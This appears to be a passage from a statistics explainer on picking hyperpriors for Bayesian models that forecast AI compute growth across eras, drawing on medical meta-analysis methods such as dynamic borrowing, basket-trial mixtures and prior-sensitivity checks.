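With a hyperprior scale of 0.5, the Bayesian interval is even shorter than the standard one, which is known to be too short. This hyperprior gives τ only a 7% chance of exceeding 0.92, the value that best fits the two eras. Friede and colleagues chose 0.5 because it covers the differences usually found between medical trials. AI eras may well differ more than trials of the same drug do, so a forecaster can use the method from medicine but needs another source for the scale.

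### Borrowing from a longer record

A forecaster who thinks a new AI era has just begun has a short record of the new era and a long record of the old one. Röver and Friede studied the same problem in medicine, where the estimate for a small trial borrows information from a large one. In their example, the standard errors are 0.8 for the small trial and 0.2 for the large one, which is close to the deep-learning era's 0.19.

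Their two limits on the pooling weight mean that the small study gets at least 5.9% of the weight in its own estimate under any hyperprior, and at least 29% under a half-normal with scale 0.5. Its share grows as the two estimates move apart, to 38% and then 63% in their two examples. Statisticians call this dynamic borrowing, because the amount borrowed depends on how well the two sources agree.

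In the 12-patient trial for Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, the absolute minimum for the trial's share was 13.5%. The same hyperprior raised the minimum to 38.9%, and the actual share was 39.5%. Röver and Friede conclude that fears of a large outside source overwhelming a small study are largely unwarranted, but most of that protection comes from the hyperprior. If a forecaster used a much smaller scale, the new era's share could fall close to the absolute minimum, and its record would then count for very little.

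Röver and Friede (2025), in *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study*, go further and turn one study into a prior for the next. One study contains no information about τ, so the hyperprior alone determines how much weight the old result gets. One of their examples uses observational data on 70 patients with Alport syndrome, a rare kidney disease, and a randomised trial with only 20. With a half-normal hyperprior of scale 0.5, the 70 observational patients counted as much as about 26 patients in the new trial. A scale of 0.25 raised that number to 46, and a scale of 1 lowered it to 13.

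The resulting prior has heavier tails than a normal distribution, which makes the borrowing dynamic. The prior loses influence when the new data clearly disagree with the old, and how easily it does so depends on the hyperprior's family. Röver and Friede compared families with the same median for τ and found that the 70 patients provided a similar amount of information under each, equivalent to 23 to 27 patients. But the 95% range for the new log effect was nearly three times as wide under a half-Cauchy as under a half-normal.

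The same method shows what a forecaster could have predicted in 2010, knowing only that compute had doubled every 21.3 months. With a half-normal scale of 0.5, the 95% range for the next era's doubling time would have been 4.5 months to 8.4 years. The deep-learning era's actual doubling time, 5.7 months, is inside that range, though the forecaster would have given a break that large only about a 7% chance. With a scale of 0.25, the range would have been 9.5 months to 4 years, which excludes the actual figure.

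### Turning a judgement into a hyperprior

Many people who have no opinion about τ could still say what difference between two eras would surprise them. Röver and colleagues recommend starting from questions of this kind, such as what differences are plausible on the given scale and how large other known effects are. The analyst turns the answers into quantiles, either of τ itself or of the effects it implies, and then looks for a simple distribution that matches them.

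Suppose a forecaster gives a 1-in-20 chance that two eras' growth rates differ by more than a factor R, in either direction. For a known τ, the log of the ratio between two eras is normal with standard deviation √2 · τ. If τ is half-normal with scale A, the log ratio is √2 · A times the product of two independent standard normal variables. That product is larger than 2.18 in size 5% of the time, so

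ln R = √2 · 2.18 · A, which gives A = ln R / 3.08

If R is ten, A is 2.30 / 3.08, or about 0.75. The table shows the consequences of this judgement and two others. The noisy eras are again the hypothetical pair with standard errors of 0.8.

| Ratio with a 1-in-20 chance of being exceeded | Half-normal scale | Estimated break for the noisy eras | Next era's doubling time, 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
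| 4.7-fold | 0.5 | 1.3-fold | 1.7 months–6 years |
| 10-fold | 0.75 | 1.5-fold | 4 weeks–11 years |
| 22-fold | 1 | 1.7-fold | 17 days–18 years |

The question needs careful wording because the same range can lead to different prior scales. Röver and colleagues describe two medical analyses that both started from effects between half and twice the average. The first treated the τ that would put 95% of effects in that range as an extreme value, which gave a half-normal scale of 0.18. The second chose the scale so that 95% of effects would fall in the range after averaging over τ, which gave 0.32. The tenfold judgement is ambiguous in the same way, giving 0.42 by the first method and 0.75 by the second.

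Hindsight is a harder problem, because a hyperprior should contain only what the forecaster believed before seeing the two eras, and everyone who forecasts AI now knows that deep learning sped up compute growth. Someone who calls a tenfold ratio surprising may be thinking of the 3.7-fold break, and the model would then count that break twice. Two partial safeguards are to ask people who don't know the compute record, and to ask about limits on growth that would apply whatever the record had been, such as how fast companies can build chips and power plants.

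No calculation can remove the guess, because two eras provide little information about the upper end of τ. A forecaster who picks a ratio R of ten instead of 22 is guessing just as much as one who picks a scale of 0.75 instead of 1. But people can argue about the ratio between two eras more easily than about "half-normal with scale 0.75". An economist can point out that a tenfold rise in the growth rate would cut a 20-month doubling time to two months and ask who would pay for the chips. A historian can name a technology that sped up by more than that. The table also shows how much their disagreement about R matters. Moving from ten to 22 adds seven years to the upper limit for the next era but raises the estimated break for the noisy eras only from 1.5-fold to 1.7-fold.

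### A prior fitted to other technologies

Records of similar problems can replace some of the judgement. Röver, Sturtz and colleagues (2023), in *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis*, fitted a hyperprior to 40 past meta-analyses from a German health agency. They added a level to the hierarchical model, in which each meta-analysis has its own τ and all 40 values come from a half-normal distribution with an unknown scale. The estimated scale was 0.22, less than half the 0.5 that analysts in this field often use by default.

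The 40 meta-analyses contained only 131 studies, or about three each. No single meta-analysis could have estimated its own τ precisely, but together they gave a fairly precise estimate of how large τ tends to be. AI forecasters could therefore use comparison technologies with only two or three eras each, provided they had dozens of technologies.

A handful of meta-analyses wouldn't be enough. When Röver and colleagues used only the 20 most recent meta-analyses, the scale rose to 0.31, and it rose further to 0.56 with the latest ten and 0.82 with the latest five. They judged that the two smallest sets added nothing to the usual default. They attributed the increase to the smaller collections being too small to rule out large values of τ, though some of it could come from real differences between recent and older meta-analyses.

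With enough comparable cases, a borrowed hyperprior can work even for a single study. In *Meta-analysis with a single study*, van Zwet, Więcek and Gelman (2024) took distributions for μ and τ from 1,635 meta-analyses containing 18,368 trials. They simulated a copy of this collection and analysed each trial alone. Intervals that ignored differences between trials contained the treatment's average effect 82% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals that used the borrowed distributions.

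For AI, it is hard to decide which technologies belong in the collection. The forecaster has to treat the τ for AI eras as one more draw from the same distribution as the others, which means assuming that technologies are exchangeable, as well as eras. The choice of technologies matters a great deal. The log growth rates of Hanson's three modes of economic growth, from hunting to industry, have a standard deviation of 5.2. Within AI, the standard deviation is 0.93 for the two compute eras, and the possible break in the capabilities index implies only about 0.47.

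Poor selection of technologies could distort the estimate of τ as much as a bad comparison. People remember technologies that took off suddenly, so a list drawn up from memory would overstate τ. Dating eras by the sharpest bend in each growth curve would also overstate it. To build a fair collection, researchers would need to choose technologies by a rule that ignores how their growth changed, include those that never sped up, and date eras from evidence other than the growth curves. They would also need to measure similar things, because growth in an input such as spending may vary more or less than growth in what a technology can do.

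If the comparison with past cases is doubtful, Röver and colleagues suggest mixing the fitted distribution with a vaguer one. The forecaster weights the fitted distribution by the probability that the past cases are relevant, and the data can then change that weight.

### A prior on the break itself

With only two eras, a hyperprior on τ is equivalent to a prior on the break, so the forecaster can leave out τ and describe the break directly. Röver and Friede point out that this can make the prior easier to justify, because the analyst only has to think about the expected difference between two results.

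A direct prior can also include the expected direction of the change, which the hierarchical model leaves out. Suppose a forecaster expects a new technique to double the growth rate and expresses this as a normal distribution for the log break with mean ln 2 and standard deviation 0.8. The 95% range then runs from a 2.4-fold slowdown to a 9.6-fold speed-up. For the noisy eras, this prior gives an estimated break of 2.5-fold. If the same prior were centred on no change, as the hierarchical model requires, the estimate would be 1.6-fold.

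But a normal prior doesn't borrow dynamically. In this example, the estimate lies a third of the way from the prior's centre to the measured break on the log scale, however large that break is, so a measured 20-fold break would be estimated as 4.3-fold. A heavier-tailed prior, such as a Student-t, would shrink such a large break less.

The direct prior also describes only one break, so forecasting a new era requires an assumption about the next break. The simplest is to apply the same prior again, starting from the present doubling time of 5.7 months. That gives a median doubling time of 2.9 months for the next era, with a 95% range of 17 days to 14 months. The hierarchical model with a scale of 0.75 gives a median of 11 months. Almost all of this difference comes from the belief that new eras shorten the doubling time, and the compute record contains one example of that.

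### Letting an era stand apart

Perhaps deep learning was so different from earlier AI that the old record says nothing about it. Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed a model in 2016 that allows for this. They designed it for basket trials, which test one drug on patients with several diseases or types of tumour. *Systematic comparison of Bayesian basket trial designs with unequal sample sizes* (2024) sets out the model, which in the present notation is

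θ_j ~ N(μ, τ²) with probability q_j

θ_j ~ N(m_j, v_j) with probability 1 − q_j

In the first case, era j belongs to the shared distribution. In the second, it has its own prior, with a mean m_j and variance v_j that the analyst sets. The analyst also sets q_j in advance, but the data still update it, as *A basket trial design based on power priors* (2023) notes.

In a simplified two-era version with a single switch, the eras are either related, with τ = 0.3, or unrelated, in which case the forecaster's prior for the deep-learning doubling time is centred on 12 months with a standard deviation of 1 in logs. Each case starts with a probability of 50%. With the published compute data, the probability that the eras are unrelated rises to 94%, so the model largely stops pooling them. With the noisy eras, it rises only to 59%, fairly close to the forecaster's initial choice.

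A forecaster who knows nothing about an unrelated era, and gives it an extremely wide prior to stay neutral, would end up pooling it with the others. A wide prior spreads its probability so thinly that it predicts any particular doubling time badly, which raises the probability that the eras are related. With the compute data, raising the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 10 lowers the probability that the eras are unrelated from 94% to 66%, and raising it to 100 lowers that probability to 16%.

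The starting probability is also hard to justify. *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (2024) acknowledges that analysts often know little or nothing about it before a trial. Analysts can instead give it a prior and estimate it, as the simulations in *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials* (2020) do. That makes sense with many groups, but two eras give at most one example of whether a pair belongs together.

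For AI, the mixture is most useful as protection against a hyperprior that is too narrow. It helps less with forecasting the next era. If that era has a 30% chance of being unrelated to earlier ones, then 30% of the forecast comes from m and v, which are chosen purely by judgement.

### Checking what the hyperprior did

The simplest check is to plot the hyperprior and the posterior for τ on the same axes. Röver and colleagues did this for seven medical examples with two to five studies each, and in several the two curves nearly coincided. One of these combined two trials of a drug for children with liver transplants. The data were compatible with any τ from zero to 10 or 20, so the rest of the information about τ came from the hyperprior.

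The next table gives the same comparison in numbers for the half-normal hyperprior with scale 0.75.

| Distribution of τ | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 0.05 | 0.51 | 1.5 |
| Posterior, compute data | 0.39 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| Posterior, noisy eras | 0.05 | 0.49 | 1.4 |

With the noisy eras, the posterior for τ is almost the same as the hyperprior. The compute data rule out small values of τ but hardly change the top of the range. A plot of the hyperprior and posterior together would show this, whereas a reader who saw only the posterior median of 0.81 might think it came from the data.

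A second check is to see how the answer changes if the hyperprior is slightly stronger or weaker. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, raise the prior density to a power α close to 1. Values above 1 strengthen the prior and values below 1 weaken it. Instead of refitting the model, they reweight the existing posterior draws, giving each draw of τ a weight of p(τ)^(α−1). They then measure how far the posterior moves and repeat the process for the likelihood.

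They count a posterior as sensitive if their measure is 0.05 or more per doubling of α. For a standard normal posterior, that corresponds to a shift in the mean of about 0.3 standard deviations. If the posterior is sensitive to both the prior and the likelihood, the two probably conflict. If it is sensitive to the prior but much less so to the likelihood, the data are weak compared with the prior. In one of their examples, which resembles the record of years without AGI, a researcher believes that an event happens about once in 1,000 cases, checks 100 cases and finds none. The result depends on the prior because the data contain only one kind of outcome.

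Raising a half-normal hyperprior to the power α divides its scale by √α, so the calculation is easy to do by hand. Doubling α reduces the scale from 0.75 to 0.53, and halving it increases the scale to 1.06. With the compute data, the upper limit of the 95% range for the next era's doubling time falls from 11 years to about 6 when α is doubled, and rises to about 20 when it is halved. The estimate of the present doubling time stays within about 0.1 months of 6.0 months.

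For hierarchical models, Kallioinen and colleagues advise scaling only the top-level prior, which for AI eras means the priors on τ and μ and not the distribution of the eras' rates. They also warn that strengthening the likelihood is like adding data within each group, not adding groups. For two eras, doubling the likelihood's power would halve the squared standard errors, as if each era had twice as many AI systems. The compute data are already precise, so this would hardly change the posterior for τ. The check could therefore label the data weak even though they had ruled out small values of τ.

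The method is meant to catch accidents, such as a default prior in the wrong units. In one example from Kallioinen and colleagues, a prior that looked reasonable for 13 body measurements was far too tight for wrist size, which varies much less than the others. They caution against adjusting a prior until the warnings stop. A forecaster who chose the hyperprior for good reasons should expect it to affect the result when there are only two eras, and should report that it does.

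The third check leaves out the hyperprior and gives the forecast for several fixed values of τ. The second column of the table below gives the median ratio between the growth rates of two randomly chosen eras, e^(0.95τ), so that readers can pick the row they find most believable. The third column shows how well each τ fits the compute data, as a share of the best fit.

| τ | Median ratio between two eras | Fit to the data | Present doubling time | Next era's doubling time, 95% range |
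|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6-fold | 0.61 | 6.2 months | 3.3 months–3 years |
| 1 | 2.6-fold | 0.99 | 5.8 months | 1 month–10 years |
| 1.5 | 4.2-fold | 0.84 | 5.8 months | 9 days–34 years |

### What a good report contains

A reader should be able to tell which parts of a forecast come from the record and which from the forecaster. That takes the dates of the eras and the reasons for them, each era's rate with its standard error, and the judgement behind the hyperprior in terms of ratios. The hyperprior and the posterior for τ should appear side by side. The forecast itself should come with its value under no pooling and a table of fixed values of τ. For the compute data, the text could be as short as this:

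Training compute doubled every 21.3 months before 2010 (95% interval 17.0 to 29.3) and every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022 (4.3 to 9.0). The eras are divided at 2010 because graphics chips and deeper networks spread around then. The between-era standard deviation, τ, has a half-normal hyperprior with scale 0.75, which reflects a judgement that two eras have a 1-in-20 chance of differing more than tenfold in growth rate. The data raised the 5th percentile of τ from 0.05 to 0.39 but left the 95th close to 1.5, so the upper end still depends on that judgement. The estimated present doubling time is 6.0 months with pooling across eras and 5.7 without. For a new era, the median doubling time is 11 months, with a 50% interval of 5.7 to 21 months. The 95% interval, 4 weeks to 11 years, depends mainly on the hyperprior.

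The forecaster should also decide on the hyperprior and any alternatives before fitting the model. Röver and colleagues caution against routinely running a large set of alternative analyses, because the results may conflict and leave readers unsure which to believe. For a forecaster who can't choose between two scales, they suggest using a single hyperprior that reflects the doubt, such as a mixture of the two. Someone undecided between tenfold and 22-fold as the surprising ratio could give half the weight to a scale of 0.75 and half to a scale of 1, and publish one forecast.
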